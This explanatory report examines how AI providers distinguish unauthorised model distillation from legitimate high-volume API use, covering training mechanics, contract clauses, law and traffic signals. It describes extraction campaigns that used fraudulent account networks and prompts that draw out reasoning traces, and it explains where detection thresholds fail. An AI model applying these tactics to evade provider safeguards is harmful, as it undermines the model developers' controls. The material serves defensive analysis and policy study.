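# How AI providers tell model extraction apart from legitimate high-volume API use

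## Why extraction and ordinary heavy use look alike

AI providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Most customers build something with the answers, such as a support tool or a search function. Some use them to train their own models, and a few of those customers are building a competitor to the provider's model. Providers generally forbid using the answers to train a competitor and try to detect it in their traffic. This is difficult because many legitimate customers also send hundreds of thousands of near-identical requests.

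Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, separates authorised from adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (February 2026). The Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company, or when an open-source model comes with a permissive licence. Developers do this to get small models that run on a phone or cost less per answer. In adversarial distillation, someone with covert or indirect access collects the teacher's outputs, often in breach of the developer's terms, and trains a student on them. For API customers, the authorised category must also include distillation that a provider permits by contract or sells as a product. Extraction is distillation through the API without the provider's permission.

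Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines such attacks as covert, industrial in scale and unauthorised. Only the lack of authorisation separates extraction from permitted distillation, because a provider may license a very large distillation project, and a small, open one can still break the contract. Authorisation depends on an agreement between two companies, so nobody can tell from a prompt whether the use is permitted.

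### How a student learns from a teacher's answers

The distiller usually writes or gathers a list of prompts, sends each one to the teacher and saves the answers. Each prompt and its answer form a training pair. The distiller then fine-tunes the student on these pairs, which means training an already working model further, until it tends to answer similar prompts the way the teacher would.

Suppose the prompt is: "A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed?" The teacher answers: "Divide distance by time. 180 / 2.5 = 72, so the average speed is 72 km/h." The distiller stores the two texts together as one record. During training the student receives the question and the answer up to "180 / 2.5 =" and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gives "72" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The training program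 adjusts the student's parameters so that "72" becomes likelier, and at a probability of 0.8 the penalty has dropped to about 0.22. The program repeats this for every token of every answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the total penalty as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

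where $q_i$ is a prompt, $r_i$ the teacher's response to it, $r_i^{(t)}$ the response's $t$-th token, $r_i^{(<t)}$ the tokens before that one, and $P_S$ the probability that the student assigns. One train problem teaches next to nothing. Over thousands of varied problems, the student does better by picking up the method than by memorising the numbers.

A company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activations, but an outsider can do it with the teacher's text alone. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained students on 4,000 teacher responses, without the teacher's weights, token probabilities or training data. It froze the students' original weights and trained only a small set of added parameters. *SODA* (2026) proposes a more elaborate method, but treats plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the standard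 baseline for comparison. The responses a provider sells can therefore be used directly as training data, and many ordinary business customers send 4,000 requests in a morning.

A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer, is more useful to a distiller than the answer alone because it includes intermediate steps that an answer such as "72 km/h" leaves out. Providers therefore tend to hide these traces or show only a summary. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that student models trained on the summaries that commercial models return still gained some of the capability. The paper argues more broadly that the outputs that make a model useful also make it easy to imitate. A provider can't remove what helps a distiller without also removing some of what honest customers pay for.

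### What the provider cannot see

A publisher of school exercises may want the worked solution to the train problem for an answer page. A testing team may want to mark it right or wrong and add the result to a benchmark table. A rival laboratory may want it as a record in a training file. All of them can send the same prompt and get the same response. They differ in how they use the solution afterwards, on computers that the provider doesn't run.

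Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a prompt modelled on ones the company saw in real campaigns. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its insights in real data, with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any consultancy might write the same prompt, and Anthropic concedes that it may seem benign on its own. The company says the pattern becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

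Single requests reveal little because extraction methods take their queries from natural sources, such as encyclopedia-like text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) points out. Liu, Guo and Dong therefore judge a batch of requests as a whole, called a traffic window, by checking whether its mix of topics and phrasing has drifted from normal use. A window is more informative than a single request, but it is still evidence about the questions and doesn't directly show where the answers go. It can also look odd simply because the customer is doing something new.

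Providers sometimes find evidence of how customers later use the outputs, mostly from sources other than the requests themselves. Anthropic, for example, compared the timing of one campaign with the public product roadmap of the Chinese developer MiniMax. Providers have no such evidence for most of the customers they suspect.

### Four kinds of legitimate heavy user

Enterprise batch jobs are the most common source of confusion about volume. An insurer sorting ten years of claims letters by type will send them all overnight with the same instruction. The provider sees enormous volume from a single template on a narrow subject, without the pauses a person would leave. In September 2026, three US agencies advised AI companies to monitor "enterprise-scale throughput patterns", among other signals, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale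 Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) objects that heavy business workloads produce some of the same signals, so volume can't establish bad intent.

Evaluation and benchmarking teams measure how good models are by giving them fixed sets of hard questions in mathematics, science and coding, subjects that the Frontier Model Forum lists as favourite targets of distillers. One extraction method that Liu and colleagues tested even uses prompts in the style of SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension benchmark that evaluators also run. Evaluators use strong models as autograders to mark other models' answers. A team that wants to audit its grader will ask for the reasons behind each mark, and a distiller asks for the same reasons because they show how the stronger model judges quality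 and spots errors.

Academic researchers are harder to classify because some of them really are distilling. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes an effort to get a small model to summarise court opinions. In one set-up, the researchers told the teacher model to "Output only your reasoning process, and do not provide the final summary." Anthropic says the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used a similar technique, prompting Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response. The legal researchers' prompt would look like a textbook extraction attempt if it were sent through a commercial API. Allouah and colleagues had to collect commercial models' outputs and train student models on them to test how well defences against distillation hold up. Such work differs from a rival's campaign in purpose and scale,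 but providers can see only the scale from the traffic.

The last group makes synthetic data, which is model-written text, labels or examples used to train or test software. A bank might generate 50,000 invented customer complaints to check that its routing system sends each one to the right desk, and nobody would call that extraction. But if the bank also uses those complaints, with labels from the same model, to train a small classifier of its own, it has carried out every step of distillation described above. Whether it has done anything wrong depends on what the contract lets customers train and on whether a complaint sorter competes with a general-purpose model. The Forum lists synthetic data generation among the common methods of adversarial distillation, but notes that people also use every method on its list for benign reasons.

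### Why providers and governments care, and what critics reply

Providers worry that a competitor can use distillation to gain capabilities in a fraction of the time, and for a fraction of the money, that it would take to develop them. Anthropic made this case in February 2026 when it accused three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts. It also argued that distillation gives foreign laboratories another way to close the gap that US export controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at much lower cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

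The other worry is that a student model may copy a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible because a student learns what its training pairs contain, and a million coding solutions include hardly any examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request. The Frontier Model Forum expects models distilled for coding to keep the skill and little, if any, of the safety training. But the new developer can add safety training of its own, so the danger depends at least as much on that developer's conduct as on the distillation. Anthropic more or less conceded this in October when it complained that companies have "in practice" released distilled models without proportionate safeguards. That claim is about what particular companies did, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

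Critics say that providers and governments are treating a normal technique as an attack. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the three agencies on 9 September 2026, one day after their advisory. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation "inherently a neutral technical method" that developers everywhere use, and says the accusations have no factual or legal basis. It accuses the United States of double standards, because American companies have themselves reported distilling Chinese models. It also says the American providers' contracts impose unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions. Xinhua, the state news agency, also reports a threat of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese firms on this pretext, in its English article *China firmly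 opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The ministry had made a similar argument in July, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that statement odd because the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Both claims can be true, though they fit together awkwardly.

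Criticism also comes from outside government. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the American start-up investor Y Combinator, said of Chinese distillation "I would do nothing" and raised the idea of an American distillation regime.

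The two sides disagree less than it sounds, since Anthropic and the three US agencies also call distillation legitimate. The dispute is about permission. The charge of double standards is weak, because a company that distils an open-source model under a permissive licence has permission. The ministry's objection to contract terms is stronger, because if permission alone separates authorised distillation from extraction, the provider decides what counts as extraction when it writes its terms.

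### Two ways to be wrong, and the order of decisions

A provider checking traffic for extraction can miss it, or can flag legitimate use, which is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the provider flags, and the detection rate is the share of extraction cases that it flags. To interpret either rate, a reader needs to know whether a "case" is a request, a traffic window or a whole account.

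A more sensitive detector catches more distillers but also flags more legitimate customers, such as insurers. Liu and colleagues first set α, the largest share of benign windows the provider is willing to flag, and then look for the detector that catches the most extraction without exceeding that limit. They prioritize limiting false alarms partly because too many would wear out the analysts who have to read them.

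Even a low false positive rate can harm legitimate heavy users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a rate below 0.1 percent for Anthropic's classifiers, and also that Anthropic may block a legitimate request and charge for it even though the model returned nothing. If that rate is per request, a batch job of a million requests could lose up to about a thousand of them. Wrongly blocked customers complain, but undetected distillers stay quiet, so a provider that judges its classifiers by complaints will learn about false positives but not about the extraction it missed.

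A two-week-old account might send 300,000 physics problems over a weekend and ask for full working each time. The provider first has to establish whether its contract forbids what the customer might be doing. It then needs signals, such as what the prompts have in common and whether other accounts are sending the same ones. Under zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, much of that evidence is gone before an analyst can look. The provider also has to set a threshold for when weak signals together justify a person's time. If the account passes that threshold, the provider checks further, which may be as simple as asking the customer what the physics is for. It should choose a response, anywhere from a warning to a ban, only after that check. It also needs an appeals process, because the account may belong to a textbook publisher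 on a deadline.

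## What the terms of service allow and forbid

The customer who sent 300,000 physics problems over a weekend may not have broken any rules, depending on the contract and on what the customer is building. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers use a model's answers in their business but forbid them to train certain models on those answers. Each provider describes the forbidden models differently, so the same project can comply with one contract and break another.

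### How the three bans differ

Under the 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Carahsoft, which sells software to US government agencies, distributes a copy of OpenAI's agreement that contains the same ban. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to technology companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* records that the revised version was still online on 21 October.

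Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* took effect on 23 March 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* shows them still posted in October. Google's customers may not use the services to "develop models that compete with the Services", or try to extract or replicate the underlying models. Google gives the Gemini API and Google AI Studio as examples of these services.

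OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. Anthropic forbids using its services to build any competing product, and mentions models only as an example. If a company has Claude write the software for a rival chat app that runs on an open-source model, it isn't distilling Claude, because it trains nothing on Claude's answers. But on a plain reading, it still breaks Anthropic's terms.

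The timing of a breach can differ too. OpenAI restricts how customers use the answers, so a company that collects them for a support tool and trains a rival chatbot on them two years later breaks the agreement when it trains the chatbot. Anthropic bans accessing the service for a competing purpose, and the same company could argue that it had no such purpose when it sent the requests. Anthropic would have trouble proving otherwise from old traffic, but it also forbids customers to "duplicate the Services" and could rely on that clause instead.

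Google's terms used to be much stricter. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) banned customers from using the services to develop any machine learning model, even a non-competing one.

### Exceptions for classifiers and fine-tuning

OpenAI makes two exceptions to its ban. Customers may train models whose main purpose is to "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they don't distribute those models or sell them to third parties. The first exception covers classifiers, which sort things into categories, and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages. Customers may also use answers to fine-tune models that OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. Both exceptions also appeared in OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms*.

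A company that sells a classifier loses the automatic permission granted by the classifier exception, but the exception doesn't ban the sale. OpenAI would still have to show that the classifier competes with something it offers. OpenAI could argue in reply that the exception would be pointless unless at least some classifiers already counted as competitors. Both readings are reasonable.

Google has no such list in its Gemini terms. A private classifier is safe there simply because it doesn't compete with the Gemini API.

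Anthropic's contract has no classifier exception either, but its help centre article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits customers to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's own. Its examples include content categorisation, summarisation, information extraction and semantic search. This is more generous than OpenAI's exception because it covers summarisers, which write text rather than only classify it, and doesn't require customers to keep these tools private.

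On the same page, however, Anthropic prohibits customers from using its services to train AI models at all "without our written permission". It also lists "Using Outputs as training targets for models" among the prohibited uses. A training target is the text that a student model is trained to reproduce, such as the worked solution to the train problem. Anyone who trains a summariser on Claude's summaries is using outputs as training targets, so Anthropic both permits and prohibits the same project. The most charitable reading is that the ban applies only to competing models, since the sentence introducing the list is about those.

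Anthropic names its Usage Policy as part of the contract, but not the help page. It has listed unauthorised training on prompts and results in that policy as an abuse of its platform, so a cautious customer would ask for written permission. However, Anthropic's own website gives a private summariser as an example of what customers may do, so a cautious analyst at the company wouldn't treat one as a breach.

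The standard terms may not determine what a large customer is allowed to do. If documents conflict, OpenAI gives priority to the order form, which sets out what a particular customer buys. Later changes to the standard terms generally don't apply to an order form that both sides have signed. An analyst who reads only the current public terms could therefore accuse a customer of a violation for something OpenAI had earlier agreed to.

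### Resale, location and publication

Some clauses can let a provider establish a violation without evidence that the customer trained a model. OpenAI forbids customers to resell or lease account access, trade API keys, or get around rate limits. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval, a restriction absent from an earlier version of its terms. Both companies allow customers to build the model into products for their own users. An app that just passes prompts through to the model could count as either resale or a permitted product, and many aggregators sell something close to that.

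All three providers also limit where customers may use the service. OpenAI can suspend a customer for offering access outside supported countries, and it bars use for the benefit of anyone on US restricted-party lists. Google requires customers to stay within its available regions. Anthropic makes its policy on supported regions part of the contract, and since September 2025 it has also excluded companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions. Ownership and location are often easier to prove than the purpose of a million prompts, so if the physics account belongs to a subsidiary of an excluded company, Anthropic can bar it without establishing what the prompts are for.

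Rules on publishing and benchmarking vary more. Anthropic's Commercial Terms have no clause on either. OpenAI's agreement includes a separate Sharing and Publication Policy. Google Cloud is stricter about models it has released only as previews. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict customers to evaluation and testing, and forbid them to show the output to a third party. Google exempts a list of named models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them on its enterprise agent platform. A university could break the contract by printing a sample answer from an unlisted preview model in a paper.

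Cloud companies have also long restricted the publication of benchmark results, using terms known as DeWitt clauses after a computer scientist whose database tests displeased Oracle. In *DeWitt Clause*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reads the general terms as forbidding customers to publish results for Cloud Spanner, a Google database, without written consent. Google Cloud (2026) lists a clarification of customers' benchmark testing rights in December 2025. A team that benchmarks Gemini through Google Cloud should still check the current clause before publishing results.

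### Distillation that providers sell

Providers also sell distillation as a service. In October 2024 OpenAI launched Model Distillation, which let customers store a large model's answers, fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model on them and measure its performance. OpenAI's second exception allows this. The smaller model stays on OpenAI's servers, and customers can use it there but can't download it.

Amazon announced a similar product in December 2024 for Bedrock, its platform for models from several developers. The customer supplies prompts, and Bedrock collects a large model's answers and uses them to fine-tune a smaller model from the same developer. A customer can use this to make a smaller Claude model behave more like a larger one, but not to train another developer's model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, in a copy hosted by the security company Contrast Security,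 forbid building competing products or training competing models, as its own API contract does.

Google lets customers tune its models on their own uploaded examples. It may keep those examples to retune the model when the supported models change, and it deletes them when the customer deletes the tuned model. The Gemini terms do not explicitly permit tuning a Gemini model on Gemini's answers, but a tuned model that runs only inside Google's service would hardly compete with it.

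These products address Anthropic's two main objections to outside training, which are that a model trained elsewhere may lose its safety measures and that Anthropic cannot see how people use it. When the student model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can monitor its use and earns money from every request. However, the customer becomes dependent on one supplier.

The first half of an authorised project may look exactly like extraction, but the training takes place on the provider's own machines, so the provider can then check for a fine-tuning job that uses the answers. It has no such record to check when an insurer or a textbook publisher sends similar traffic.

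### Six cases

The table shows how the standard terms apply to six customers, assuming none has a negotiated agreement. "Yes" means the training clauses permit the project.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank labels 10 million documents | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not with a restricted preview model | Nothing, until the bank trains a model on the labels |
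| A shop trains a private ticket classifier | Yes, under the classifier exception | Yes, going by the help page | Yes | Anthropic's ban on "training targets" |
| A start-up trains a coding model and sells it | No | No | Almost certainly not | Very narrow coding tools |
| A university publishes a dataset of model answers | Probably | Open | Probably, but not search-based answers | Whether publication helps others train competitors |
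| A benchmark team stores all outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not search-based answers | Teams that work for a rival developer |
| A customer builds test data for its own app | Yes | Yes, unless the app competes | Yes | Later use of the test data for training |

The bank is the easiest case, although it has the heaviest traffic. None of the three training bans mentions volume, so ten million labels are as acceptable as ten. The labels are business records, like the output of any other software. If the bank later uses them to train its own sorting model, it will be in the same position as the shop and can still rely on OpenAI's exception as long as it doesn't share the model.

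The start-up has the weakest position. All three companies sell access to models that write code, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on Codex, its coding product. A general model can translate an obsolete programming language into a newer one, as the start-up's model does, so the start-up would be selling to people who might otherwise pay for the general model. The start-up might argue that its model does only this one job, which no provider offers as a separate product.

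The university's case is harder because the people who might train on the dataset never agreed to the terms. OpenAI assigns its rights in the answers to the customer and requires the customer to hold its end users to the restrictions. But OpenAI defines an end user as someone who uses the customer's account or application, which excludes people who only download the dataset. Anthropic goes further and forbids customers to "support any third party's attempt" at the banned conduct. Publishing a few thousand answers about court opinions would hardly count as supporting a rival laboratory, but publishing a million worked solutions, formatted for fine-tuning and advertised as a way to build an open alternative to Claude, probably would. The terms don't specify where the line falls between these cases.

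None of the three bans exempts academic research. If the university trains a student model itself, it again matters whether that model competes with the provider's, and a free model may take customers away from a paid one. Allouah and colleagues trained student models on commercial models' outputs to test defences against distillation. This was useful security work, but a strict reader of these clauses could still object to it. Researchers can ask for permission in advance, and some providers negotiate access for them.

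Google forbids customers to "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" answers produced with Grounding with Google Search, a feature that bases answers on search results. It also allows customers to store the text of those answers only for a few narrow purposes, which is a problem for benchmark teams, who have to store outputs so that their scores can be checked. Measuring the quality of an answer is presumably a way of analysing it, so an ordinary accuracy test could break the terms even if nobody trains a model on the answers.

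A benchmark team at a rival laboratory may use stored answers only to find out where its own model falls behind, and never train on them. Under OpenAI's wording, this might still count as using output to "develop" a competing model. But AI companies routinely compare their models with each other's, and a provider that objected would have to stop making such comparisons itself.

All three contracts allow customers to generate test data as long as they don't also train a model on it. Anthropic's terms may make an exception if the app being tested competes with an Anthropic product, because building test data for it could count as accessing the service to build a competing product.

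### Is "competing" too vague?

Critics can fairly object that a ban on competing does little to separate forbidden uses from allowed ones when the provider sells products in almost every field. OpenAI's Service terms cover products for healthcare, financial services, coding, website building, business listings and agents that make purchases, and almost every commercial model competes with at least one of these.

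Suppose a small company trains a model to sort hospital letters by urgency and sells it to clinics. The model is a classifier, but it falls outside OpenAI's exception because the company sells it. It may compete with OpenAI, since a clinic could use OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare to do the same sorting. Under Google's terms the model almost certainly doesn't compete, because the comparison there is with developer services such as the Gemini API. It probably doesn't compete under Anthropic's terms either, because Anthropic lists content categorisation as a permitted use and doesn't say that the customer must keep the tool private.

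Product launches make this worse, because a company could train a model for writing business listings when OpenAI had no such product, and then find itself competing after a launch. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the test applies on the day of training or for as long as the model is on sale. The Gemini wording improves on an earlier version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, whose ban was even wider, covering models that compete with any service or software under the agreement.

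Courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, which would normally protect the customer. Anthropic tries to avoid this rule by stating in its terms that neither party counts as the drafter. Customers who click to accept the standard terms therefore bear the risk of vague wording they had no say in.

A general-purpose chatbot trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude on any reading of the ban, and large extraction campaigns aim to build such models, so the objection doesn't defeat the ban as a whole. The bank and the shop are safe on any sensible reading. The vagueness hurts the companies in between, which sell specialised models. Before a provider acts against one of them, it should be able to name the product that the customer's model competes with. If the provider has to search its own catalogue to find one, the customer probably couldn't have known that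 its model would count as a competitor.

### What the law adds to the contract

A customer who trains a forbidden model has broken a contract, but the contract also limits what the provider can recover. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. A laboratory that spent $2 million on Claude in that period and saved $50 million in research costs would owe at most $2 million. OpenAI can seek more. Its exclusion of lost profits doesn't apply when a customer breaks the use restrictions, and its 12-month cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which planned extraction probably is. Both companies can also ask a court or arbitrator to order the customer to stop. The quickest remedy is to cut off access, which Anthropic may do if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules.

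Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, rejects the description of distillation as theft, which politicians and AI companies often use. Theft would be far more serious than a breach of contract. The commentary, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished from Lawfare in July, finds that no form of intellectual property fits distillation well. Copyright in the model's code doesn't cover it, because distillation doesn't copy the software. Under US law an AI system can't be an author, so the model's answers have copyright only where a human contributed enough to them. Patents don't fit either, because imitating a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method.

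The providers' own contracts support the point about copyright, since both OpenAI and Anthropic give customers whatever rights the companies have in the answers. Anthropic transfers those rights only "Subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms", so it could argue that a distiller never received them. But if nobody holds copyright in an answer, Anthropic would have no copyright to withhold.

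Trade secret claims are the hardest to judge. The law protects only information that its owner makes a reasonable effort to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Sokhansanj thinks the strongest argument for a trade secret claim is that mass distillation takes unusual efforts, such as coordinated proxy accounts, which let a distiller learn more about the model than an ordinary customer could. Even then, each answer is of a kind that a legitimate user could get. Sokhansanj treats *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* as the outer limit of such claims. In that case, a US appeals court let a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes go ahead. Each quote was public, but the defendant had allegedly gathered enough of them to rebuild a valuable part of a private database. This closely resembles distillation, but Sokhansanj distinguishes the case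 because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The distinction is sound because a language model isn't a database of stored answers, although a judge might care more about how the information was collected.

Sokhansanj also concedes that the analysis would change if distillers obtained hidden reasoning traces, but writes that there is no evidence that they have. The concession may come to matter, because Anthropic has built classifiers to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning, which suggests that some have been trying. Full hidden traces would be much more like a secret than ordinary answers are.

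Using a false identity changes a customer's legal position more than training a rival model does. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that users exceed their authorisation when they enter areas of a system that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to see. So a customer who registers honestly, pays and then trains a rival model has probably not committed computer fraud.

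A customer who returns under false names after a ban faces more legal risk. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to reach protected records. The comparison is imperfect because those defendants obtained private records, whereas a banned distiller with a fake account gets answers that the provider sells to the public. Still, the provider had revoked this customer's access, and the customer lied to regain it. Records of earlier bans, payment details and identity documents may therefore matter more in court than the prompts. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February are more legally damaging than the 16 million exchanges sent through them.

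In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, a bill that would let the government impose sanctions over distillation. (Sokhansanj calls it the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.) Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation, and would prefer Congress to help companies share information about fraudulent accounts. Sokhansanj also warns that if the government defines distillation as trade secret theft to act against foreign companies, that definition could spread to private lawsuits in the United States.

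Part of this caution rests on doubt about how much distillation helps. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges with Claude, against 3.4 million for the Chinese laboratory Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek may have done no more than Elon Musk described when he testified in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only the traffic that one provider detected, and 150,000 well-chosen answers can be more useful than millions of careless ones. But they do show that counting exchanges is a poor way to measure harm, which is a reason not to write a volume threshold into law.

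The bill's effect on researchers depends mostly on how Congress defines improper copying. If the definition covers any training that breaks a provider's terms, a university could face sanctions for training a model on another model's outputs to test a defence, and a provider could widen the offence by changing its terms. If the definition requires fraud or the evasion of a ban, an openly registered research team would not need a special exemption, and the start-up with its coding model would also fall outside the definition.

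## Which signals separate extraction from legitimate workloads

The most detailed public data on extraction come from campaigns that providers described in 2026. Anthropic's February figures cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in the first week of July. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* reports that the activity grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. OpenAI shut the operation down on 28 July, by which time there were 15,000 suspicious users. Google has also disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

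| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, against Claude | Over 150,000 | Not published | Unknown |
| Moonshot, against Claude | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | About 3,800 if there were 900 accounts, 17,000 if there were 200 |
| MiniMax, against Claude | Over 13 million | Not published | Unknown |
| All three together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
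| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | About 4 |
| Google's case | Over 100,000 | Not published | Unknown |

The averages of 670 and 4 aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic didn't publish the period over which it counted, and OpenAI counted only prompts that matched the pattern it was looking for, so the same users may have sent others. But neither figure would stand out in a provider's records. A programmer with a coding agent can send 670 requests in a few days, and almost anyone who pays for a chatbot sends four in two days. A per-account limit low enough to catch OpenAI's distillers would also have caught nearly all its customers.

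Exchanges per account also varied widely around Anthropic's average. If Moonshot had 900 accounts and shared none with the other laboratories, DeepSeek and MiniMax had about 23,000 between them, with roughly 570 exchanges per account. Some of the accounts may also have carried legitimate traffic. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' unrelated requests.

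### Volume, and a benchmark run larger than DeepSeek's campaign

The three US agencies that issued an advisory in September treat high query volume as a warning sign. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes them as saying that distillers send thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". That is hard to accept for the lower end of the range, because the insurer with its claims letters sends far more queries than that, and a benchmark team can exceed DeepSeek's total in a weekend.

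Suppose the team has a benchmark of 12,000 questions. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the team runs the whole set five times and averages the scores. Scores also depend on how the instruction is worded, so it repeats everything under three different prompts:

$$12{,}000 \times 5 \times 3 = 180{,}000 \text{ requests}$$

At two requests per second, the team's 180,000 requests take 25 hours, and they probably all come from one account. That is more than the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic gives as its minimum for DeepSeek. If the team then has the same provider's model mark each answer, it sends another 180,000 requests.

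Request count is a poor measure of how much training material a customer has collected. If a team sends 180,000 multiple-choice benchmark questions and asks only for a letter, it collects 180,000 letters. If it asks for 500 tokens of working each time, it collects 90 million tokens, enough for a sizeable training set. Total output length is therefore a better measure, though it misses distillers who want only grades.

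A provider can also check whether the total makes sense. The insurer's job should end when it has processed all its letters, and the benchmark team can explain its total of 180,000 as a product of three numbers. A distiller has no natural stopping point, because more varied examples usually help. The provider can also check which questions a customer sends. Publishers often divide public datasets into training and test questions. An evaluator mostly wants the test questions, while a distiller has reason to avoid them, because training on them would spoil its own measurements. This check fails if the benchmark is private or if the distiller is willing to cheat to inflate its scores.

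### What the requests contain

Anthropic lists "highly repetitive structures" among the hallmarks of a distillation attack. All four groups of legitimate heavy users also produce them, because software writes their prompts from a template, a fixed instruction with a slot for the part that changes. The text in the slot is more informative than the repetition. The insurer puts in a letter of several hundred words and gets back a single label, while a distiller usually puts in a short question and gets back a long answer, because it is collecting the answers. Comparing input length with output length quickly clears most labelling jobs of suspicion.

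A bank that generates invented complaints for testing also sends short instructions and collects long texts, so comparing prompt and output lengths doesn't distinguish it from an extractor. Counting the accounts that use the same template can help. Anthropic published a data-analyst prompt that hundreds of coordinated accounts had sent, and a bank with one testing project has no reason to spread its template across that many accounts.

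Subject matter is harder to use as a signal, because both a narrow focus and a broad one can count against a customer, and treating both as suspicious would implicate almost every large customer. Anthropic warns of traffic that concentrates on one capability, but it also says that DeepSeek targeted reasoning "across diverse tasks". Legitimate traffic can be broad too. A benchmark team covers physics, law and medicine equally because its benchmark does, and a maker of test data deliberately covers every category of complaint.

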